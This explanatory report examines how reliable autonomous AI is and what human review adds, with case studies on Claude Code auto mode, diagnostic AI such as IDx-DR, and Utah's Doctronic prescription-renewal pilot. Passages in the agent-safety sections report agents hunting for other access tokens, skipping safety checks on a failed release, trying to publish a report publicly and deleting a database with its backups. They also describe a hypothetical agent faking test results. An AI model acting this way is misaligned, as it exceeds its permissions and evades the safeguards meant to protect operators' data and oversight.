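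The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and a developer whose own customer database is at stake may check more carefully. Anthropic also used the result to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. In its other comparison, which covered sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

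The automated check also does worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, which it still recommends. Careful review may well be better than the automated check, but the testers' results suggest that people do not keep it up for long.

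### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

People who know a subject well also accept bad advice from a machine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

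The physicians who received only correct advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the wrong advice affected only the three cases it concerned, it lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

The trial shows that these physicians failed to catch many of the errors in the advice. It doesn't show that they would have done better on their own, because it compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without advice. Experience only partly protects against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the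 share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

Reviewers do better when they are shown where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, some of whom saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green rating for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings from three other language models. Physicians given this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

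### Rare failures are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. WBUR (2011) gives an example from Wolfe, based on laboratory experiments. If 20 of 40 bags contain weapons, a typical screener misses about four of the 20. If 20 of 1,000 bags do, the screener misses eight or nine. Wolfe and two colleagues later found a similar effect in people reading mammograms, who missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

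The effect may be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

If the same thing happens when people review AI agents, human approval becomes less useful as the agents improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes a dangerous error on 1% of tasks and its reviewer catches 90% of them, so one error per 1,000 tasks gets through. A new version makes a tenth as many errors, but the reviewer catches only half of them because they are now so rare. One error per 2,000 tasks gets through, so a tenfold drop in the agent's errors has only halved the number that get past review. The reviewer used to prevent nine errors per 1,000 tasks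 and now prevents one per 2,000, while being paid the same. An operator who measured the reviewer's catch rate only on the old agent would not know that it had fallen.

Searching an X-ray is different from reading a command, and nobody has shown that the numbers from one apply to the other. The testers' decline over a session fits the pattern, but boredom would explain it equally well. Human supervisors of automated cars also have to stay alert for rare failures. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, made this difficulty widely known.

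Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that searchers missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response. This suggests that many misses came from answering too fast rather than failing to see the target. People who approve an agent's commands may also realise a moment too late what they have agreed to, so a short delay before a destructive command takes effect could help.

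### Limiting what a failure can cost

Operators can also make failures less severe, whether or not anyone reviews the agent's work, most simply by narrowing its permissions. If PocketOS's token had only allowed changes to web domains, the agent could not have used it to delete the volume.

Undo works by delaying the harm. Railway now marks data for deletion and erases it 48 hours later, which leaves time to recover it if someone notices the mistake before then. People notice a missing database within minutes, but they may not notice a few hundred wrong prices for weeks. Undo also covers only some kinds of damage. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased tables inside a database asked Railway to recover them as it had recovered PocketOS's data, and Railway replied that this was a very different situation.

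Backups need to be stored where the agent can't reach them, and someone has to check that they work. Grigorev's system now builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a query on it, so he would lose about a day's data at most. The operator also needs to limit the total an agent can refund in a day, because an agent that can refund up to $100 at a time can still lose $500,000 by issuing 5,000 wrong refunds.

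An agent may try to get around a barrier. In Anthropic's log of internal incidents, one agent searched for other access tokens after a login failed, and another retried a failed release with an option that skipped the safety check. The limit therefore has to be in the payment system or the database, where the agent can't change it. Crane makes the same argument about the rules in Cursor's instructions, which the agent could read but which did not stop it.

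A less accurate agent with good limits can be safer than a more accurate agent without them. Suppose that an agent does 10,000 tasks a year, and that one in ten of its failures would destroy a database and cost $500,000, while every other failure costs $200. Suppose also that the limits stop 99% of the destructive failures, so that each one stopped costs $200 instead.

| Agent | Failures per year | Databases lost per year | Expected cost per year | Chance of losing at least one database in a year |
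|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate, no limits | 100 | 10 | $5,018,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% accurate, no limits | 10 | 1 | $501,800 | 63% |
| 99% accurate, with limits | 100 | 0.1 | $70,000 | 10% |
| 99.9% accurate, with limits | 10 | 0.01 | $7,000 | 1% |

The 99% agent with limits fails ten times as often as the 99.9% agent without them, but costs about a seventh as much. Many companies could accept a cost of $70,000 a year and a 10% chance of losing a database, especially if the agent saves them much more, but few would accept a 63% chance of losing one.

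The less accurate agent does better overall only if the limits stop a little over 90% of the destructive failures. Safeguards that an operator counts as separate may fail together, as PocketOS found when a single command deleted both the data and its backups.

Some harms can't be limited in this way. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked it, but if the report had gone out, no backup could have made it private again. An email to the wrong person can't be undone either, and often neither can a payment to a fraudster.

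Human approval is most useful for the few actions of this kind. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, and an automatic filter selects 200 for review, including 9 of the 10. Dangerous actions then make up 4.5% of what the reviewer reads, instead of 0.1%. Wolfe's findings suggest that the reviewer should catch a larger share of those nine than if they had to review all 10,000 actions, but the tenth will not be reviewed.

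### Better models and more cautious companies

Choosing a better model also reduces the number of failures. In a hypothetical case, one agent cheats on 1% of its tasks, for example by faking a test result, and another cheats on 50%. The first is the better choice, but it would still cheat 100 times in 10,000 tasks. The cheating rate also counts every case equally, whereas the Princeton safety scores give more weight to severe violations. An operator could use the rate to choose between models, but would still need to limit what the chosen model can do.

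Some companies seem to have become more cautious about dropping human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat of companies that use autonomous agents. The share that already let some changes reach production based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

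Part of the fall could be due to who answered, because the two surveys sampled different groups of volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and the August one had only 140 respondents. A more useful finding may be that 61% of the companies that test agents before release had seen at least one AI agent or feature pass its tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed. These companies have good reason not to rely on tests alone, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that if they go back to having a person approve every change, they may gain less protection than they expect.

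### What an insurer would charge

Insurance can turn a rare, large loss into a regular cost, provided that someone can work out the price. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose this formula for the premium:

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

E[L] is the expected loss and CVaR₉₅(L) is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer uses θ to add a margin to the expected loss and λ to set the extra charge for the tail.

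For the hypothetical Systems A, B and C, the average losses in the worst 5% of cases are 1, 2 and 2. System A would be the cheapest to insure, and B and C would cost the same, although each of C's failures is a hundred times larger than B's. An insurer worried about bankruptcy would need to look at a smaller share of the worst cases or cap each claim.

Xu and colleagues argue that the price of insurance should depend on the customer, the task and the actions the agent takes, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment but ruinous in a financial one. They consider a general-purpose agent uninsurable by itself, because an insurer needs a defined role with fixed permissions to compare one job with another.

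They also separate paying for losses from preventing them. Human review is worth paying for when it prevents more in losses than it costs, which depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose that an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $500,000 loss, for an expected loss of $50, and that review costs $20. Review is worth paying for if the reviewer catches half of such errors, which saves an average of $25 per action, but not if the reviewer catches 13.6%, which saves $6.80.

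Xu and colleagues report that controls that intervene when an agent's actions look risky enough cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% across 1,000 real records of coding agents. The researchers used their own rules to assign dollar losses to the agents' actions. They tested their insurance premiums on simulated customers because insurers do not yet have a claims history for AI agents. The accuracy of the premiums therefore depends on the researchers' assumptions.

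Insurers normally protect themselves by covering many customers whose losses are unrelated. This doesn't work when one faulty model update affects all of them. Suppose each year there is a 1% chance that an update costs every customer $10,000. An insurer with 100,000 customers then has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion, and adding customers only increases that amount. Xu and colleagues conclude that policies would need limits or exclusions for shared failures, or that larger insurers or a government would have to cover those losses.

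## An AI that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. Digital Diagnostics now sells it as LumineticsCore. In its main trial, IDx-DR gave the right answer for 89% of patients, which is close to the 90% success rate of the Princeton researchers' agent and far below the three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) they want. IDx-DR is therefore a counterexample to the view that autonomy always requires several nines.

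The system detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. Patients often have no symptoms early on, when treatment works best. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph each eye twice and send the pictures to the software. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the software returns either "more than mild" retinopathy, with advice to refer the patient to an eye specialist, or a negative result, with advice to screen again in 12 months. A specialist examines the patients who follow up a referral, so only the negative results take effect without an expert's check.

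### The pivotal trial

A pivotal trial is the main study behind a company's application to a regulator. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care practices. Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The maker paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the maker from accessing the software or the results until the trial ended.

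The trial measured two kinds of accuracy:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears.

Neither is enough alone, since a test that referred everyone would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

To establish who had the disease, certified photographers took a second set of pictures, in stereo and covering more than twice as much of the retina as the first set. They also measured the retina's thickness with a scan to detect swelling. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing IDx-DR's results.

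Both methods gave a usable result for 819 people. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7% (89.5% before adjustment). The researchers needed to adjust the figures because, partway through, they had sought out patients with high blood sugar to find enough cases of disease.

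The researchers had set goals in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the results beat both. However, they tested only whether the true values were above 75% and 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% goal.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory image set. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the novice photographers and partly to the stricter reference diagnosis, which could reveal disease that IDx-DR's own pictures did not show. Anyone relying on the laboratory figure would have expected about a quarter as many missed cases.

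IDx-DR also checks whether it can read the pictures. If it can't, the operator tries up to three times, then widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three times more. If those attempts also fail, the system gives no diagnosis. This happened to 33 of the 852 patients who had a reference diagnosis, and 10 of the 33 had the disease. In the summary of its decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA tells clinics to retest or refer such patients. If clinics refer them all, 88% of patients with the disease are sent to a specialist, compared with 83% if clinics treat "no result" as "no disease".

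### Thirty-one missed patients or 120

Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes use IDx-DR and 240 of them have more than mild retinopathy, about the same proportion as in the trial. The system flags 209 of the 240 and misses 31. It also needlessly refers 71 of the other 760. It clears 720 people, about 1 in 23 of whom have the disease.

How bad it is to miss 31 patients depends on what would happen to them without the AI. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites research in which only 50% to 60% of Medicare patients with diabetes had a yearly eye examination, and 30% to 40% in smaller health systems and poorer cities. A perfect examination that reached half of the 1,000 patients would find 120 cases and miss the other 120. Real examinations also miss disease in the patients they reach. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which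 ophthalmologists looking directly into the eye found 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease that the same grading standard identified.

The comparison assumes that nearly everyone will be examined if the camera is in the clinic. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, which tested this. The trial randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two diabetes clinics in Baltimore to either an IDx-DR examination on the spot or a referral with an explanation of why eye examinations matter. All 81 in the AI group had the examination, but only 18 of the 82 in the referral group (22%) had one within six months.

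The AI group's perfect attendance is not very surprising, since they had the examination at the visit where they joined the trial. IDx-DR flagged 25 of the 81 patients in that group, and 16 of those 25 saw an eye specialist. Judged against a retina specialist's review of the group's images, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease and 15 did not. If patients with and without the disease kept their appointments equally often, about six of the 16 who saw a specialist had it. In the other group, a similar number of people, 18, saw a specialist, but none of them had the disease.

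These numbers are small, and IDx-DR is not authorised for anyone under 22. Because the specialist reviewed every image so that no case would be missed, ACCESS tested how many patients the system reaches, not whether it is safe without that review.

### Patients who are flagged and never seen

Nine of the 25 patients flagged in ACCESS did not see a specialist within six months, and attendance can be much lower. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) describes a trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania, run by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) with a Tanzanian hospital. Most patients who needed a referral did not attend a specialist clinic within eight weeks, though 35.9% of those screened with AI did, compared with 18.2% of those screened in the usual way. In a Rwandan trial that *The Role of Artificial Intelligence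 in the Diagnosis and Management* reviews, 51.5% of patients who immediately got the AI's result went to their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader.

The table applies these attendance rates to the 1,000 patients in the example.

| Screening method | Diseased patients found | Diseased patients seen by a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect specialist examination, half attend | 120 | 120 |
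| IDx-DR for everyone, all flagged patients attend | 209 | 209 |
| IDx-DR for everyone, 64% attend (ACCESS) | 209 | 134 |
| IDx-DR for everyone, 36% attend (Tanzania) | 209 | 75 |

IDx-DR gets more diseased patients to a specialist than the perfect examination only if more than 57% of the patients it flags attend their referral. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because if half the patients keep routine appointments, surely more than a third would attend a referral. Even so, when attendance is this low, a clinic would gain more by helping patients reach the specialist than by raising the software's sensitivity from 87% to 95%.

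### Why the FDA accepted these errors

The FDA's reasoning depends as much on the disease and the clinic as on the software. IDx-DR answers one narrow question and responds to suspected disease with a referral. Retinopathy usually worsens slowly, and patients are supposed to come back every year. The maker also accepts liability for the system's mistakes.

The system can be tested because it answers a narrow question, but patients may not realise how narrow that question is. In the pivotal trial, IDx-DR did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, because it does not look for glaucoma. In a Danish study of a different system, ophthalmologists noted findings other than retinopathy in 96 of 183 patients, including signs of glaucoma and cataract (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening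 in primary care*). The FDA requires a warning about this limitation, but a patient with a negative result may still skip the examination that would have found the other disease.

Slow progression gives the system another chance to find a case it missed. The share of cases missed would fall from 12.8% after one test to 1.6% after two if errors were independent from year to year, but they probably aren't. In a separate test reproduced by Innolitics, operators put 24 patients through the whole procedure ten times each, and 23 of them got the same result every time. That consistency is excellent, but it also means that repeating the test straight away would rarely correct a mistake. Waiting a year helps mainly because the disease may have become easier to see.

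The trial gives some support for that. IDx-DR flagged all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. With only 16 cases, however, the true miss rate could be as high as 17%. It did less well on swelling at the centre of the retina, flagging 16 of the 19 patients in whom the thickness scan found it. Judged by the photographs and scans together, 51 patients had disease that threatened their sight, and IDx-DR missed 4 of them, for whom a year is a long time to wait.

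The FDA also argued that a yearly visit to an eye specialist would catch some of the patients the device missed. But the case for the device is that about half of patients don't make that visit, so the patients who gain most from IDx-DR are also the least likely to have its errors corrected.

The evidence for having a doctor check the negative results is thin. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a Spanish screening programme in which general practitioners reviewed the output of another AI system. Out of 22,962 examinations, they referred 180 that the software had cleared. Specialists found no retinopathy in 150 of these and moderate or severe disease in only three, and an ophthalmologist who re-examined the one severe case saw no signs of it. These results suggest that review by a non-specialist would add many more needless referrals than correct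 ones. They don't prove that the software missed very little, because the practitioners may have missed some of the same cases.

Referral is a safe response because a specialist examines the patient before anyone treats the eye, and guidelines recommend a yearly examination anyway. It is less safe where specialists are scarce, because healthy patients referred by mistake take appointments that diseased patients need. The rarer the disease, the larger the share of referrals that are mistaken. In the Danish study, only 19 of 336 images showed retinopathy, and 31 of the 45 images that the software flagged were false alarms, even though its specificity was 90.2%.

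*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, and calls this arrangement exceptional. It gives the company a financial reason to limit errors, and a clinic that can't judge retinal images may be unwilling to use the system without it. But a patient who goes blind years after a false negative would have to show that the disease was visible at the time of the screening. The manufacturer's liability also doesn't help a patient whom the system correctly flagged but nobody followed up.

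### Other cameras and other patients

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for use with one camera and required a plan stating how much the software could change before the company must seek a new review. *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model* cites two studies of EyeArt, a rival system, that show why these limits matter. EyeArt's sensitivity was about 95% in both, but its specificity was 85.3% in an American study and 54.0% in the English screening programme. Among the 760 healthy patients in the earlier example, the American rate would produce 112 needless referrals and the English rate 350.

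The definition of disease can affect a diagnostic AI's measured accuracy as much as the choice of patients does. When researchers tested IDx-DR on Dutch patients, its sensitivity was 91% by one grading scale and 68% by another, according to the review that covers the Rwandan trial. Its sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was about 62% to 64%, much lower than in the American trial.

Krogh and colleagues found a more basic failure in the Danish clinics, which used a system called RetinaLyze with a different camera and no eye drops. The software rejected no images for poor quality, but human checkers judged 18.6% of them unreadable. Sensitivity was 73.7% across all images and 80.0% with the unreadable ones excluded, though there were too few cases to estimate it precisely. Escalation works only if the system can detect when it should escalate, and this one gave results for images that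 experts could not grade.

Published averages tend to leave out patients whose images can't be graded. *From validation to public health impact*, an overview from October 2026, cites a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89% across 34 studies of real-world use, but these figures cover only images good enough to grade. A clinic also has to know how many of its patients will have no usable image and what will happen to them.

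A less accurate system can still be worthwhile if it reaches more patients. Digital Diagnostics has tested a newer version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye and covers less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the company-funded study of that version, reports a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 82.2%, both below the goals of the 2018 trial. On sensitivity alone, the handheld version would need to reach only 7% more patients than the original to find as many cases. It would also refer almost twice as many healthy patients, so it is much more useful where specialists have time to spare.

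### Clearing normal scans without a radiologist

Some newer systems divide the work in a similar way, reporting on scans that look clearly normal and sending the rest to a radiologist. Most screening scans are normal, so this could save a lot of work. The danger is almost entirely that the software will clear an abnormal scan.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI systems that sort chest X-rays in this way. Across the studies, the systems flagged 97.8% of abnormal X-rays. The three largest studies show that a single figure like this can be very misleading.

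| Study | X-rays | Share cleared by AI | Abnormal X-rays missed | Missed per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, routine screening | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 of 260,348 (0.1%) | 0.9 |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 (3.8%) | 0.8 |
| India, general population | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 (33%) | 1.0 |

In all three studies, about one cleared X-ray in 1,000 was abnormal, yet the Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. It was right 99.9% of the time, or three nines, because abnormal X-rays were rare. A system that called every X-ray normal would have been right 99.7% of the time. IDx-DR is right much less often, but it is much better at finding the disease it looks for.

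The Moscow result is probably too good. The review lists no false alarms and counts 45% of the X-rays as abnormal, although it gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. If the true share was in that range, the same 290 misses would be about 0.25% to 5% of the abnormal X-rays. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use, but most of these researchers work for the Moscow health department's research centre, and only two of the 11 studies followed X-rays as they came in. In Britain, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, an article from April 2026, points out that there is no settled framework for who is responsible for an error. Doctors also have to agree on what "normal" means, for instance whether an old healed fracture counts.

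For mammograms, a large Norwegian study gives a clearer idea of how many cancers software would miss if it cleared scans. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* examined what would have happened if software had cleared the 70% of examinations it scored as least suspicious. It would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found, or about one for every 6,700 examinations cleared. Both radiologists had rated 12 of those 107 as suspicious. The cleared group also included 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, those found between screenings. Radiologists had not caught these at screening either, so the software would not have added to that number, but they show that a low score does not rule out cancer.

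A Spanish trial tested this approach on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. Cases that the software rated low-risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the researchers also ran standard double reading on the same women, so no participant depended on the software alone. The AI approach found more cancers and cut the radiologists' workload by almost two-thirds.

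Much of that saving may be possible without removing the radiologist. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk without replacing human readers, and the reading workload fell by 44%, according to experts quoted in Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*. The comparison between the two trials is rough because they used different systems in different countries, but it suggests that letting software clear scans alone would save about another 20% of the original workload. A screening programme would have to weigh that saving against the cancers missed in scans that no radiologist reads.

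## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

The FDA authorised IDx-DR only after a trial whose goals the researchers had set in advance. Utah instead let patients use an AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions under supervision, while the state collected evidence. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the programme as the first state-approved one in the country to let an AI legally take part in renewal decisions. If the early results are good, the state plans to let the AI act alone.

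### What Utah allowed

Only licensed professionals may prescribe medicines in Utah, so the state had to suspend some of its rules. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI products. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. The office, the state's licensing division and the company signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), the first renewals followed in December, a month before the public announcement.

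Under the agreement, the licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber. The AI is also exempt from the usual requirement that telehealth providers keep medical records and make them available to patients. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue. The waiver lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. The office can end it at any time.

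The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the medicine and it is on an approved list of about 190. The list includes vitamin D and melatonin, but also apixaban, which prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can cause dangerous ones. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

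A patient pays $4, proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit medical guidelines, it recommends renewal. Otherwise, it escalates the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician if they have doubts.

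### Three phases, and no pass mark

Part 3C of the agreement's second schedule sets out how physicians' checks will shrink.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Type of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Assistant |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Autonomous |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Autonomous |

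Phase two is already autonomous use, because a patient may have been taking the tablets for days by the time a physician objects.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in phase two, but the signed agreement requires a review of every decision. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (April 2026) also says that a clinician reviews each prescription soon after it goes out.

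Accounts of phase one also conflict. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, but the signed agreement requires review only for the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take. The approved list has at least nine classes, so the reported rule would require at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could act alone in all of them. The signed version therefore requires far less evidence than the article reported, though the office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state may have changed the count since.

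Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires the company to measure and report how often physicians agree with its AI, but does not specify the rate needed to move to the next phase. The state has required only "consistent safety" in phase one, which leaves the deployment threshold to the judgement of officials. A separate Utah pilot does have set thresholds. Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

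### What a clean record would show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 reviews with no serious errors, the limit falls to 0.24%. The AI could then still make as many as 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

Even those limits are optimistic, because they hold only if the reviews are independent and the reviewing physicians notice every serious error. The reviews may not be independent, since some patients renew two or three medicines and a mistake about a patient's kidneys could affect all of that patient's renewals.

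The sampling in phase three would be slow to reveal a rare problem. If the AI renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month and made a serious error on one in 1,000, it would make about ten serious errors a month. A 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. Sampling can eventually show that something is wrong, but it doesn't protect most of the patients affected before then.

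Mistakes are also much more dangerous with some medicines than with others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of the renewals are for blood thinners such as apixaban and 0.4% are for flecainide. The table shows how high each group's rate of serious errors could be after a clean record.

| Medicine | Limit after 250 clean reviews | Limit after 1,250 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All medicines together | 1.2% | 0.24% |
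| Blood thinners (10 reviews, then 50) | 26% | 5.8% |
| Flecainide (1 review, then 5) | 95% | 45% |

A clean record for all medicines together could therefore come mostly from reviews of allergy tablets and blood-pressure pills. It would provide almost no evidence about flecainide, where a mistake could kill. Reviewing 250 decisions in each class would help with the blood thinners, which have their own class, but not with flecainide, which the list groups with common blood-pressure medicines.

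One solution would be to decide separately for each medicine when the AI can renew prescriptions without a physician's approval. The AI could renew vitamin D on its own after a short trial, while physicians continued to approve every renewal of a blood thinner.

### Why agreement with physicians is a weak test

Both Utah pilots rely heavily on how often physicians agree with the AI. This is a reasonable test of whether the AI follows ordinary medical practice, but it counts every disagreement equally. A physician who wants to ask one more question about a hay-fever spray lowers the rate by as much as one who stops a fatal combination of drugs. Legion's first pass mark allows four disagreements in 250 requests, however serious they are. If physicians rejected 4 of the 10 blood-thinner renewals in the example above and approved everything else, the AI would pass with an agreement rate of 98.4%.

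A high agreement rate is also easy to reach when most requests are harmless. If 99 of every 100 requests deserve approval, software that approved everything would agree with a perfect physician 99% of the time. The Indian chest X-ray system reached 99.9% accuracy for the same reason.

Doctronic's application to Utah cites the company's own earlier study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases but its main diagnosis matched in only 81%. So in at least 18% of cases, the AI and the clinician chose compatible treatments but disagreed about what was wrong. The study covered new complaints, so it offers little evidence about renewals.

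The biggest weakness is that the physician may be missing the same information as the AI. For example, a hospital might have told a patient to stop taking a medicine, but the pharmacy's records still list it and the patient doesn't mention the change. If the AI recommends renewal and the physician approves it after reading the AI's notes, the case counts as agreement. The two opinions are not independent, because both rest on what the AI collected. Physicians may also defer to the AI's recommendation, as many did in the Pakistani trial when the advice was deliberately wrong.

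The American College of Physicians similarly argued in a letter to the chair of Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe for independent use. A better test would be to plant difficult cases, such as a patient with a recent bleed who asks for more apixaban, and count how many the AI escalates. Developers could run thousands of these cases without putting any patient at risk.

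### The first five months

Figures for the pilot's first five months came out in May 2026. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% for reasons such as complications or the need for new laboratory work.

News reports have given both 91% and 97% as the rate at which physicians agreed with the AI. Both numbers are correct. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining cases, that physician asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of all cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate, given what the AI had gathered.

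Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages give these results:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Escalated | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

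The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. If the second physician had also read the approved cases and questioned just 3% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 88% of the AI's recommendations. The 91% figure probably understates the AI's performance, because a physician who asked for more information had not necessarily found an error. Neither rate would meet Legion's pass mark of 98%.

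The 87 overly cautious escalations matter less for safety, because a needless escalation takes some of a physician's time and may delay the patient's medicine, while a wrong renewal can injure someone. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would make the service more useful, but the AI could also approve some cases that it now correctly escalates. Reviews collected before such a change would be evidence about a different version of the system.

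### Results to September

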